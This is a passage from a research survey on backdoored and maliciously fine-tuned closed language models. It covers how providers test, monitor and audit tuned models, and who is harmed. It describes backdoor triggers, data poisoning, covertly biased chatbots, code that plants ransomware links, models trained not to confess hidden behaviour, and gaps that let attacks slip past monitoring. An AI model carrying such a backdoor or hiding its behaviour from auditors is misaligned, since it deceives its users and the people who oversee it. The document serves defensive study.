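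Other backdoors have changed much less during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues found that it sometimes strengthened what remained of a backdoor, from 6% to 12% in one model and from 34% to 42% in another, while three other models changed by at most two percentage points. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, one backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of tasks after supervised tuning and on 92.7% after preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The much larger growth in Zhang's experiments probably depended on the planted behaviour earning reward. A backdoor that inserts security flaws might not grow this way, because the flaws needn't help the model complete its task.

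A provider should therefore test a model after every round of training, including reinforcement learning on data that nobody has tampered with. In Zhang's experiments, 100 test prompts after supervised tuning would have had at most an 18% chance of producing the behavior even once. After reinforcement learning, 20 prompts would have had a 94% chance, even at the lowest held-out rate of 13%. To detect the behavior, the tester would still have had to give the model its tools and record which outside sources it consulted. Zhang also recommends monitoring during reinforcement learning, when a provider might notice a rare behavior becoming steadily more common.

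OpenAI's customers could not readily use this sequence of training in mid-2026, because no model on its list was open to both supervised and reinforcement tuning. The danger is greater where one organisation tunes a model and another trains it further. A contractor could hand over a model that passes every test, and the company that receives it could unknowingly strengthen the hidden behaviour through its own training. Microsoft (2026) was still expanding its reinforcement tuning service in April, when it let customers train o4-mini from at least 13 regions.

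### Monitoring after release

The provider's last check is to monitor live traffic once an application starts using the tuned model. In *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), OpenAI told customers that it continuously ran automated safety evaluations on tuned models and monitored their use.

Live traffic has an advantage over any test because it is much larger. If a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, an application that handles a million requests a day has a 63% chance of receiving it in one day and a 95% chance over three days. Real users may also write prompts that no tester would think of, and in live use the model has access to its tools and data.

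But the provider has to recognise one bad exchange among a million good ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the good exchanges would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real case. It would also have to classify the bad exchange as harmful, and the systems that OpenAI and Microsoft describe look mainly for other things.

OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, describes a system that classifies requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to GPT-5. It can also delay an answer while it runs further checks, or block an individual user if the developer has assigned that user an identifier. It currently applies such blocks to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.

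This system is suited to catching users who seek dangerous information from a model that is working properly. A victim of a backdoor may ask an innocent question and get a dangerous answer. The user identifiers are optional and supplied by the application's developer, so OpenAI can't rely on them if the developer is the attacker. OpenAI describes these classifiers only for GPT-5 and later models, but the models customers can still tune belong to the GPT-4.1 family. OpenAI may monitor those models in other ways, but the guide gives no details.

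Microsoft checks answers as well as prompts. Its default filters cover its usual four categories of harm, protected material such as copyrighted text, and prompt injection, in which a user's text tries to override the model's instructions. A separate system looks for patterns of abuse over time. Microsoft scores a customer's traffic by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour seems intentional, for example because someone keeps trying to get around the safeguards. A language model may then review samples of suspicious traffic, and Microsoft employees can step in when the automated review is too uncertain.

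This system could detect a backdoor that produces openly violent answers, but one that did so only once in a million requests would score low on frequency. The system might not flag insecure code or a recommendation for the wrong bank at all. Customers with confidential data can also apply to exempt their traffic from review by Microsoft's employees, which Microsoft acknowledges may make detection less accurate.

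A provider would need a different kind of monitoring to catch each of these subtler harms. It could scan the programs the model writes for security flaws and compare their frequency with the base model's. It could count recommendations over thousands of conversations to detect biased advice. To detect leaks, it would need to know which data each user is allowed to see and where the application normally sends information. The provider can do the first two with its own records, but it needs the customer's help to detect leaks.

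When Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. For a company whose contractor planted a backdoor, that email could be the first warning. If an attacker owned the account, the email would reveal that Microsoft had noticed something. If the provider itself recognises a backdoor, it can stop serving the model immediately and search its logs for earlier cases. But OpenAI stores logs for 30 days by default, so they might show no earlier use of a backdoor that someone uses only a few times a year.

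## Auditing the whole fine-tuning job

Data screening happens before the tuned model exists, and the post-tuning tests that OpenAI and Microsoft describe don't appear to depend on what the customer uploaded. A fine-tuning audit examines the data and the tuned model together, so an auditor who notices a strange phrase repeated in the training file can put it into test prompts and see whether the tuned model misbehaves where the base model does not.

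### An agent that reads the data and questions the models

Egler and colleagues automated this work in October 2025. Their auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, running as an agent with general instructions and no extra training. It could read the training file one example at a time, or get a summary of the whole file from a cheaper model that read it in pieces. It could also run code, and ask the base model and the tuned model the same question to compare their answers. For testing, it had a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, which Qi and colleagues had used in 2023.

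The agent could run this benchmark in its standard form or rewrite the requests to test for a possible attack it had noticed in the training data. Several of the malicious models looked fairly safe on the standard version and gave harmful answers only when a request took the form they had been trained to answer. The agent often worked out that form from the training file. With a backdoor, for example, it could find the trigger in the file and then confirm by experiment that the trigger stopped the model from refusing.

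An audit usually lasted about 20 turns. The agent decided which tools to use and when to stop, then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10 with written reasons. A provider would flag every job whose score reached some threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more malicious jobs but also more innocent ones.

The researchers tested the agent on 13 models they had fine-tuned from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's API. Eight were malicious. Two of these stopped refusing harmful requests under a particular system prompt, and two came from covert malicious fine-tuning. Of the other four, one showed emergent misalignment, one had a backdoor, one came from subliminal learning, and one was trained on a few harmful examples hidden in a large file. The five benign models were trained on two general question-and-answer datasets, protein data, Kashmiri texts, and the insecure code for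 teaching purposes that Betley's team had used as a comparison.

For each combination of tools, the agent audited each model 20 times, which gave 160 audits of malicious models and 100 of innocent ones. The table shows the detection rate at three false positive rates.

| What the auditor could use | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
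| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Data and questions, with a second agent reviewing ten audits | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

Questioning the models was nearly useless to an agent that hadn't seen the training data, because it had no basis for choosing questions. The largest gain came from letting an agent adapt the benchmark to what it had read. More tools didn't always help. An agent with more ways to probe a model also found more to criticise in benign models, and letting an agent with the training data also question the model lowered the detection rate at 1% false positives.

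The second agent in the last row received the conclusions of ten separate audits of the same job. It could read their full transcripts and investigate further before giving its own score. This helped because single audits varied a lot, and the agents running them sometimes fixated on one odd example. With the same tools and no false positives allowed, a single agent caught only 5.6% of the malicious jobs.

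Subliminal learning was the hardest type to catch. When the agent did flag it, this was often because the wording of the prompts seemed suspicious, which had little to do with the hidden trait. Covert malicious fine-tuning and the hidden handful of harmful examples were also hard to detect from a few lines of data, though summaries of the whole file solved much of the problem for the harmful examples. The backdoored model got some of the highest scores, possibly because Claude had read about research on "sleeper agents" during its training.

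### How firm the 1% is

With 100 audits of innocent models, a 1% false positive rate means one false alarm. Allowing no false alarms would have lowered the detection rate with all tools from 56.2% to 6.2%. Small changes to the tools also shift the results sharply. An agent with every tool except code execution had a detection rate of 4.2% at a 1% false positive rate and 59.5% at 5%. The true difference between these two auditors is probably much smaller than the gap at 1%.

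One false alarm in 100 independent audits would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.03% and 5.4%. These audits weren't independent either, because they covered only five models. Suppose that the auditor always flags a fraction q of innocent jobs, because of something in their content, and never flags the rest. The chance that five randomly chosen jobs include none of the first sort is

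(1 − q)⁵

If q is 10%, that chance is 59%, and if q is 45%, it is still 5%. The researchers also set the threshold after seeing the scores, so the 1% applies to their own test set and may not hold for new customers. But they deliberately included difficult innocent jobs, so ordinary business data might cause fewer false alarms.

A different auditing method had a similar or slightly higher false-alarm rate on a larger set of clean models. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports that, in three runs on 48 clean models, the method flagged one, two and one of them, or 2% to 4%. Three of the four false alarms were for the same model, which had learned from its training task to use the word "record" in nearly every answer. The method couldn't distinguish that kind of habit from a planted bias.

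### Most alarms would be false

Let π be the share of jobs that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are correct is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

If 10 of 10,000 jobs were malicious and the all-tools figures held, the auditor would catch about 6 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 100 of the 9,990 innocent jobs, so only about 5% of its alarms would be correct. In Zhang's 2026 study, 4.5% of the auditors' alarms were correct, though the attack and the mix of cases were different.

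For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.056%, or one innocent job in 1,800. A provider could be reasonably sure of a rate that low only after auditing more than 5,000 innocent jobs without a false alarm. The second agent's record of no false positives is therefore encouraging but far from enough to establish such a low rate. Even 100 audits of innocent jobs without a false alarm would be consistent with a true rate of 3%, or 300 false alarms in this example.

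Human review makes these numbers much more manageable. The auditor writes an explanation that includes prompts a reviewer can rerun, so checking an alarm should take far less time than auditing a job from scratch. At an hour each, the roughly 106 flagged jobs would take one person less than three weeks. If reviewers confirmed 90% of the malicious jobs and cleared 95% of the innocent ones (both invented figures), the provider would block five attackers and wrongly refuse five honest customers. The four or so attackers the auditor never flagged would still get through. Reviewers would also have to read private training data from many innocent companies.

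Some cases would also be hard for reviewers to judge. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were rarely coherent enough to be useful. Training on Alpaca, one of the general collections, is known to weaken refusals. The code for teaching could give working exploits to someone who wanted them. The agent also gave high scores to the protein model, which it thought was spreading false medical information. In at least some of these cases, the agent correctly flagged a problem with the model and was wrong only to suspect the customer. A provider could add examples of refusals to the training data and retrain the model, which would be fairer than closing the account.

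A further problem with treating any harmful answer as proof is that a skilled auditor can also get harmful answers from a benign model, as Egler and colleagues acknowledge. The relevant evidence is how much more easily the tuned model produces them than the base model does when the auditor uses the same methods on both.

Repeated attempts favour the attacker. If each malicious job independently had a 56.2% chance of detection, an attacker who submitted three would have an 82% chance of getting at least one past the auditor. Closing the account after the first confirmed case removes most of this advantage, which is another reason to have people confirm alarms quickly.

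Cost is less of an obstacle. An audit using only the data and questions took several minutes and cost about $1, while the tuning jobs in the study cost $120 on average. Ten such audits plus a second agent would cost more than $10, which is still modest for a $120 job, but many customers pay much less. At Microsoft's starting price, a job with a thousand short examples costs under $3, so the provider would spend several times the job's revenue on auditing it.

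Egler and colleagues conclude that the agent needs more work before a provider could rely on it. Their attempts to distract it failed, but they expect a sophisticated attacker could do better. They also thought that access to the models' internals, which the agent did not have, would improve detection.

### Probes that read a model's activity

A provider that holds the weights can look at a tuned model's activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on them. If h is the list of activations at one layer after the last token of a request, a typical probe estimates the probability that the request is harmful as

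p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

where w and b come from training on labelled examples. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model.

In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025) tested probes as a defense against covert malicious fine-tuning. They fine-tuned separate copies of the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B on innocent and malicious data, then trained a single probe on activations from several of the copies. The probe's accuracy ranged from 96.8% to 100% on seven sets of disguised harmful requests. It reached 99.5% on a type of disguise absent from its training data.

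OpenAI's public moderation tool recognised almost none of the same requests. A separate leading model, told to look for hidden messages, scored between 45.8% and 100%, depending on the disguise. The tuned models scored between 87.4% and 99.9% when asked to judge the requests they received, but a provider can't safely rely on their judgement because the attacker helped to train them.

The probe works because a model has to represent the meaning of a disguised request internally to act on it. But the probe did poorly on disguised requests when the researchers trained it only on plain ones, so the provider needs some examples of covert attacks to train it. Youstra and colleagues didn't test the probe against attackers who adapt to it. The probe also monitors live use and classifies each request separately, so even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms.

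### Comparing the two sets of weights

A provider can also subtract the base model's weights from the tuned model's. For one table of weights, the result breaks down into separate directions of change:

W_tuned − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each u is a direction in the layer's output, each v is the input pattern that produces it, and σ is the size of the change. With LoRA, the difference is BA. If B has 16 columns, there are at most 16 directions to examine, however large the table is.

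*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the largest directions to detect unknown triggers. Its system records how strongly ordinary requests push the model's activations along each direction, and flags any request that falls outside the usual range. Across nine kinds of backdoored open-weight model, it flagged 93% to 100% of requests with a trigger the first time one appeared, and wrongly flagged less than 1% of ordinary requests. The backdoors switched off refusals, and some of the models had learned them through LoRA.

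The false positive rate should fall as traffic accumulates. If requests are broadly alike, the n-th one has a 2/n chance of setting a new highest or lowest value along a given direction. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

2t / n

The researchers watched 40 directions in each layer, which comes to 1,280 in a model with 32 layers. After a million requests, the limit is about 0.26%.

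This is the most promising result so far against triggers, because it doesn't depend on a test prompt containing one. A provider that holds back flagged answers can also protect the first victim. However, the method detects unusual requests, which may be harmless. It might flag a travel company's model that had learned to answer rare questions in Icelandic as if it had a backdoor. It was also less reliable for behaviour without a fixed cue. In models that researchers had trained to forget a topic, it recognised between 36% and 95% of questions about that topic.

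*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* applies the same kind of weight comparison before release. It keeps only the strongest direction of change to isolate a planted behaviour from everything else the tuning altered.

### Comparing what the two models do with ordinary text

Comparing activations can reveal what a job was about even if the auditor has no access to the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 random web texts through a base model and a tuned model and averaged the difference in their activations over the first five tokens:

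δ = average of (h_tuned − h_base)

They then translated δ into related words and added it back to the tuned model's activations to exaggerate whatever the tuning had changed. A model trained on false facts about baking produced words such as "culinary", although the web texts were not about cakes.

An agent that received these results and could send the models five prompts identified the broad aim of training for 91% of 33 tuned models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The comparison also exposed a model that had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning, the type of attack that Egler's auditor found hardest.

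All of these models had learned from very narrow data. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace, and mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of it. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, got better results on such mixtures by comparing logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token before turning them into probabilities. For each token v after a text x, they calculated

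Δ = score_tuned(v | x) − score_base(v | x)

and counted which tokens were most often among those that tuning had raised the most. Small changes to unlikely tokens add up this way even if the model never writes them. In models with several planted biases, the method pointed to more than a third of the biases without any questions aimed at them.

Neither comparison reveals the customer's intent, since fine-tuning a model for an honest bakery would also leave traces of cake. The result is mainly useful for deciding what to investigate. The provider already has the training file, and a trace that doesn't match its apparent subject would be a particularly good reason to look further.

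Parekh (2026) tried to measure harm more directly in *CANARY*. The method filters the difference in activations through a sparse autoencoder, the tool OpenAI used to find the toxic persona, and discards features related to style. The model's score is the size of what remains. This score almost perfectly separated models trained on data with 1% harmful medical advice from clean ones, while the models' answers showed nothing unusual until harmful advice made up 7.5% of the data. Training on harmless legal material didn't raise the score.

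The main tests used a model with half a billion parameters, and the largest model tested had two billion, so the results may not carry over to models like GPT-4.1. The method also needs a clean fine-tuned model from the same field to define a normal score, and a provider wouldn't have one for every customer. Its threshold permits a false positive rate of up to 2.5%, which means wrongly flagging up to 250 of every 10,000 clean jobs.

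Even with both models available, an auditor may struggle to tell which differences came from the training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to adapt a sparse autoencoder in stages, changing the text and the model separately. This helps distinguish features that the tuning added to the model from features that are only new to the autoencoder.

### Asking a tuned model what it learned

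The GPT-4o that Betley's team trained on flawed code rated its own code as insecure, so a tuned model can report something about what it has learned. Researchers have tried to make such reports more reliable by training a second small addition to the weights, called an introspection adapter. They tune many models to have known behaviours, then train one adapter that makes each model describe its own behaviour correctly. They hope the same adapter will work on a model whose behaviour nobody knows.

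Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, got models to describe even behaviour that depended on a trigger, but an adapter trained for one of their two settings was essentially useless in the other. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used larger models and a much wider range of planted behaviours. They tested their adapter on nine versions of Llama 3.3 70B that had undergone covert malicious fine-tuning, an attack the adapter had not been trained on. A summariser turned each model's answers into five guesses about what the model had learned. At least one guess was right in 57.8% of attempts, and the method identified seven of the nine models at least once. The models described their loss of refusals but never mentioned the disguise that went with it.

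The 57.8% measures how often one of five guesses was right about a model known to be malicious, so it isn't comparable to the detection rate of Egler's auditor. The researchers report no matching false positive rate for innocent customers, though they warn that the adapter often describes behaviours that aren't there. In one test, 33.0% of answers from two models that deliberately hid their abilities described this behaviour, but so did 15.8% of answers from comparison models, which had other hidden behaviours but not this one. One such answer therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is hiding its abilities.

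Attackers may also train a model not to admit to its hidden behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with concerning hidden behaviours and trained them not to confess. An investigating agent that could only chat with the models, and was allowed ten guesses, found the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool, which used another model to generate many varied openings for the target to complete, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined the model's internals did worse overall, and they often made the agent less successful on the models with the strongest training against confession.

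Shenoy and colleagues report 59% for their adapter on the same 56 models, barely above that best tool's result. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often failed to use good evidence they had, or couldn't tell it from noise. Giving Egler's auditor a set of probes might therefore help less than the probes' accuracy suggests.

Self-reports could be more useful for detecting accidental damage, since an honest customer has no reason to train a model to hide anything. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 publicly shared fine-tuned models, many trained for tasks unrelated to safety. They measured how each had changed in 13 categories of harm and trained an adapter to report the changes. The adapter worked to some extent on models and categories left out of its training. A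 provider could use these reports as a quick first check before running full safety tests.

Most other results in this area come from behaviours that researchers planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that such results can vary significantly with how the model was trained, and that it is unclear whether they carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. The doubt about natural behaviour matters less for deliberate attacks, since attackers also plant behaviour, but an attacker would choose a method that is hard to audit.

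### Whether providers run such audits

There is little sign that providers audit the whole fine-tuning job. Youstra and colleagues wrote in 2025 that providers' safeguards concentrated on screening the training data. OpenAI and Microsoft also tell their customers about post-tuning tests and live monitoring, but neither describes using the training data to design tests for the tuned model, or routinely comparing its weights with the original model's. They might do so privately, since publishing the details would help attackers.

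OpenAI can examine its own models in this way, as its researchers showed in 2025 when they measured the toxic persona inside tuned versions of GPT-4o. Anthropic has the expertise too, since researchers there or on its fellowship programme contributed to several of the studies above.

OpenAI has less reason to build an auditing system now that it is closing its fine-tuning service to new jobs. There is still reason to audit the models that customers have already tuned, particularly at Microsoft, where some can run until October 2027. A provider that still has the training files could audit these models now, even though they have been released, starting with those that serve the most people.

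## Who is harmed by a backdoored model served through an application

A fine-tuned closed model stays on its provider's servers, so other people can use it only through an account that sends it their requests. Whoever controls that account decides what the model is for, what it may do and what to tell its users about it. The attacker may be that person or someone who tampered with the model or its training data earlier.

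### From the tuned model to the user

A question typed into an application goes first to a server run by the operator, the company or person running the application. The server adds a system prompt, and sometimes documents or a list of actions the model may request, then sends everything to the provider with the tuned model's ID. The provider runs the model and returns an answer, which the server shows to the user or turns into an action, such as a refund. The operator can switch to a different model at any time without anything changing on the user's screen.

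| Party | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Person who tuned the model | The training file and the tuned model's answers in tests | The weights, and live conversations in someone else's application |
| Operator | The system prompt, users' messages, answers and actions | The weights, and the training file if someone else did the tuning |
| User | The application's answers | The system prompt, which model is answering and how it was trained |
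| Provider | The training file, both sets of weights, requests and answers | What the operator promised users, who they are, and what happens after an answer leaves its servers |

Whether an attacker needs a trigger depends mostly on who else will test the model. A malicious operator only has to get past the provider and avoid complaints from users. An attacker inside an honest company also has to get past the company's own tests and keep the backdoor unnoticed during months of use by people who would report a fault.

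### Users of a dishonest application

The clearest examples come from FAR AI, a research organisation that tested OpenAI's API in 2023. *We Found Exploits in GPT-4's Fine-tuning & Assistants APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023) presents the results as stories about an attacker, Alice, and an innocent user, Bob. The applications are fictional, but the team did fine-tune the models.

In one hypothetical scenario, Alice advertises a chatbot called PoliticsBot as a source of impartial information, but it runs on a version of GPT-4 fine-tuned to be hostile to Hillary Clinton. When asked how Clinton compared with other secretaries of state, the model attacked her over the deaths of four Americans in Benghazi and her handling of classified emails, without comparing her to any other secretary. As few as 15 training examples biased the model significantly, and targeting Donald Trump instead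 produced similar results.

PoliticsBot needs no secret trigger, because users bring out the bias just by asking about the politician. OpenAI might see the slanted answers and still not recognise an attack. A rival campaign could openly tune a model to argue against Clinton, and its answers might look the same. PoliticsBot is deceptive because Alice advertises it as impartial, but she does not have to send OpenAI that claim. Users have a better chance of noticing the deception, for example by asking the same question about two politicians.

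In a second story, Alice runs CodeHelp, a service for people learning to program. Her tuned GPT-4 included a link to a malicious website in the code it wrote for two of three test questions. Bob is tired, doesn't notice the link, runs the code and installs ransomware, which locks his files until he pays. With only three questions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 99%, so the test shows that the attack can work but not how reliably.

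Pelrine and colleagues did not measure whether anyone changed their vote or ran the code, so the harm to users is inferred from the models' answers. Their results predate OpenAI's current tests of fine-tuned models, but those tests would probably miss a planted link because they don't cover insecure code.

A trigger would help a malicious operator less than one might expect. Suppose that each affected user has a chance c of recognising the problem and reporting it, independently of the others. The average number of people affected up to and including the first one who reports it is

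1 / c

If c is one in 500, that is 500 people, with or without a trigger. But a trigger lets the attacker choose those people and spread them over a longer time. This matters to an attacker targeting the employees of a particular company, but not to one who wants to influence as many voters as possible.

An operator who wants to spread political bias could also use an open-weight model. In Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned* (2024), a researcher describes giving an unbiased model a political slant in about a day on a laptop and warns that someone could put such a model on a website as a chatbot.

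### Companies attacked by their own staff or contractors

An employee or contractor who fine-tunes a company's model can leave a backdoor in it that remains after they leave. The company may close the person's account and change every password, but this doesn't change the model's weights. The attacker might use the backdoor to get customer records or to damage a former employer.

This attacker usually needs a trigger, because colleagues will test the model and then use it every day. Sabotage that looks like ordinary error doesn't need one. For example, if a coding model makes slightly more security mistakes than its predecessor, its users may tolerate them for a long time.

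A former contractor also needs a way to trigger the backdoor from outside. That is easy if anyone can send the model a message. A tool that only employees can use is harder to reach, unless it reads incoming email or documents that outsiders can edit.

The company can protect itself in ways that an ordinary user can't. It can ask the contractor for the training file instead of a finished model, have someone else read the file, and start the tuning job itself. It can also have people who had no part in the tuning write the acceptance tests, because a contractor who chooses the questions can easily make a backdoored model look good. These precautions may not reveal a well-hidden trigger, but they give the company evidence to examine if it becomes suspicious later.

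If the job runs in the company's own account, a failed safety test could also alert the company, but only if someone other than the contractor reads the provider's messages.

### Companies that buy an application

A hospital that buys an appointment assistant, or a bank that buys a tool for summarising contracts, may know nothing about the model inside it. The supplier holds the account with the model provider and may have hired someone else to fine-tune the model. So even if the supplier is honest, the buyer depends on people it has never met.

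An attacker who backdoors the model in a supplier's product can reach every company that uses the product. A trigger is especially useful to the attacker because it can single out one buyer. If the supplier has 50 clients, the backdoor could harm one of them while the other 49 give the supplier excellent references.

A buyer's own tests offer limited protection because, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out, backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) found that their backdoored models could even outperform the originals on standard tests, which would give victims a reason to choose them. The researchers used open-weight models and fully controlled the training, so an API customer might not achieve the same result. Still, a buyer shouldn't treat a high score as evidence that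 a model is safe.

The buyer is more likely to notice unusual behaviour by the application than the fault in its model. A contract tool that suddenly contacts an unfamiliar server should set off an ordinary network alarm. No such alarm would catch a tool that leaves one unfavourable clause out of a summary, so the buyer would notice only if an employee happened to read the full contract.

A buyer can ask its supplier whether the model has been fine-tuned, who wrote the training data and who else has tested it. But only the provider could confirm the answers, and the provider has no direct relationship with the buyer.

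### Customers who train on poisoned data

An attacker doesn't need an account with the provider if an honest customer will upload the attacker's examples. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes how someone could add poisoned examples to a public dataset that developers trust, and a developer could then train on it. A company can also introduce poisoned examples by recording a stronger agent at work and training on the recordings. If an attacker has tampered with that agent's environment, the recordings may contain behaviour the attacker wants the model to learn.

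OpenAI's and Microsoft's restrictions on new customers don't stop this attacker, who relies on existing customers' access. But the attack is much less predictable, because the attacker doesn't know who will use the data, which model they will train or what the application will do, and can't test the result before it goes into service.

Customers also rarely use a whole public collection. If a customer picks examples at random and uses a share s of a collection containing k poisoned ones, the training file will contain on average

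s × k

poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues needed between 50 and 90 for a harmless backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the customer used a tenth of the collection, 90 poisoned examples in the training file would mean about 900 in the collection, where other people have more chances to spot them.

*Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, the technical report on FAR AI's experiments, found that hostile examples could bias the model even when they made up less than 0.7% of the training data. A customer who read 100 random examples from such a dataset would have about a 50% chance of seeing no hostile ones.

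The attacker usually needs a trigger, since the customer has every reason to test the model and withdraw it if something is wrong. The provider is best placed to find the source, because only it has all the files if several customers upload the same poisoned examples. But it would have to compare private data from different companies to see the connection.

In November 2026, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft warned about poisoned datasets and model checkpoints, focusing on coding agents. The warning about datasets applies directly to closed models, because a customer can unknowingly upload a poisoned dataset to a fine-tuning API. The warning about checkpoints mostly applies to open-weight models, which people download as files. For a closed model, the closest equivalent is a tuned model that one organisation hands over to another inside Microsoft's cloud.

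Three of the people behind Microsoft's warning also worked on *Kerkoporta*, which tested the route through model files. Syros and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls both the data and the training method, then publishes the finished model for download. With the trigger present, their coding agents carried out the attacker's command in up to 96.2% of trials. That figure probably overstates the danger from poisoned data alone, because someone who slips examples into a public dataset doesn't control how the model is trained. Supervised training on a few poisoned examples wasn't enough to backdoor these models reliably, and the researchers used a round of reinforcement learning to restore ordinary abilities that the first stage of training had damaged.

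A model can also be poisoned before any customer fine-tunes it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, models pretrained on deliberately poisoned text became agents that ran malicious commands when triggered. If that happened to a closed model, the provider would be in the same position as a customer who trained on poisoned data in good faith, and everyone who used the base model would be exposed.

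### When the model can act

A chatbot can harm Bob only if he believes its answer or runs its code, but an agent can act without him. An agent works through a program that gives the model tools for actions such as reading a file, running a command or placing an order. The model writes a request to use a tool, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model decides on the next step. A malicious request looks like any other to the program, which runs it with whatever permissions the agent has, often the same as the user's own.

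The chance of harm on a given task is roughly

t × a × (1 − s)

where t is the chance that the trigger reaches the model, a is the chance that the model then misbehaves, and s is the chance that somebody stops the action in time. CodeHelp had no trigger, so t was 1, and a was about two thirds. If programmers noticed the bad link nine times out of ten (an invented figure), about 7% of such requests would end in harm. If an agent ran the same code with nobody checking it, the figure would be 67%.

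Agents also make it easier to deliver a trigger. In an ordinary chat, the trigger has to be in something the user writes or the operator adds. A coding agent reads many files on its own, and the trigger in *Kerkoporta* worked from anywhere in the model's context. Someone other than the user, the operator or the person who tuned the model could therefore set off the backdoor.

Syros and colleagues tested commands that deleted the user's work, leaked the user's command-line input or gave the attacker remote access. An attacker could make such a backdoor work with several coding agents or restrict it to one. This flexibility matters to someone who publishes a model and can't choose who downloads it. The operator of an application built on a closed model needs it less, because the operator already chooses the agent's program, tools and permissions.

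In 2023, FAR AI researchers gave a GPT-4 assistant a function that appeared to transfer any amount of money to any bank account. Instructions hidden in a document made the assistant call it. The attack didn't involve fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how easily a customer could train the same behaviour into a model. It did show that the high stakes of an action were not enough to stop the model from taking it.

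Limits set outside the model work even if nobody knows the model has a backdoor. If an agent can spend up to $200 at a time and makes 30 purchases before anyone checks the account, it can lose at most $6,000. Similarly, a coding agent that runs in an isolated copy of a project can't delete the original. Syros and colleagues recommend isolating agents this way, giving them only the permissions they need, and testing a model inside the program that will run it.

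These limits protect an honest company from its contractor or supplier, but they don't protect users from a malicious operator, because the operator sets the permissions. The provider can also do little once it has returned an answer. It may have a record of the model requesting a command, but the command runs on someone else's machine.

### People who never use the application, and the provider

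Some of the people at risk never see the tuned model. An attacker who has removed a model's refusals can use it privately to plan a fraud or write malware, and the victims cannot know which model helped. The attacker does not need a trigger to use the model this way, though one could help the model pass the provider's safety test. Because the attacker is the model's only user, only the provider is in a position to notice the misuse.

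FAR AI demonstrated one such harm with personal data. The team tuned GPT-4 to reveal email addresses, then asked it for the addresses of 20 AI researchers who were not in the training file. It got at least 10 right, including some that would have been hard to guess from a name. The addresses were presumably already in GPT-4's pretraining data, and the tuning made the model disclose them.

A criminal can also use a model that somebody else has weakened by accident. In another of FAR AI's stories, Bob fine-tunes GPT-4 on innocent data for his own application, and Alice, now a smuggler, finds that it will help her plan a smuggling trip. FAR AI found that after two rounds of tuning on innocent data, GPT-4 answered 81% of the harmful requests it tried, though some needed rewording first. Bob gains nothing from this and might first hear about it when the provider warns him about his traffic.

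If Bob has given his users identifiers, OpenAI can block Alice alone, but Bob has to stop her from opening a new account. OpenAI advises operators to disguise email addresses and internal user names before sending them as identifiers, which protects users' privacy. As a result, if OpenAI discovers a backdoor, it may know which identifiers received bad answers but be unable to contact those users. It would have to ask the operator to tell them, and the operator might be the attacker.

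The provider is also a victim, though it is seldom the attacker's main target. An attacker who wants to embarrass the provider doesn't need a trigger, since obvious misbehaviour attracts more publicity. The provider has to investigate, deal with angry customers and perhaps defend itself in court, and users may blame its base model for behaviour that a customer trained into a separate version. But it can limit its losses by switching off the tuned model.

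### Whether it has happened

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a customer backdooring a closed model and using it against other people. All the backdoored closed models described so far come from researchers' experiments. A systematic search of incident databases and providers' threat reports might still turn up a little-known case.

*Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Microsoft researchers could plant a backdoor by editing as few as ten neurons, but had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. The technique requires direct access to the weights, so an API customer couldn't use it.

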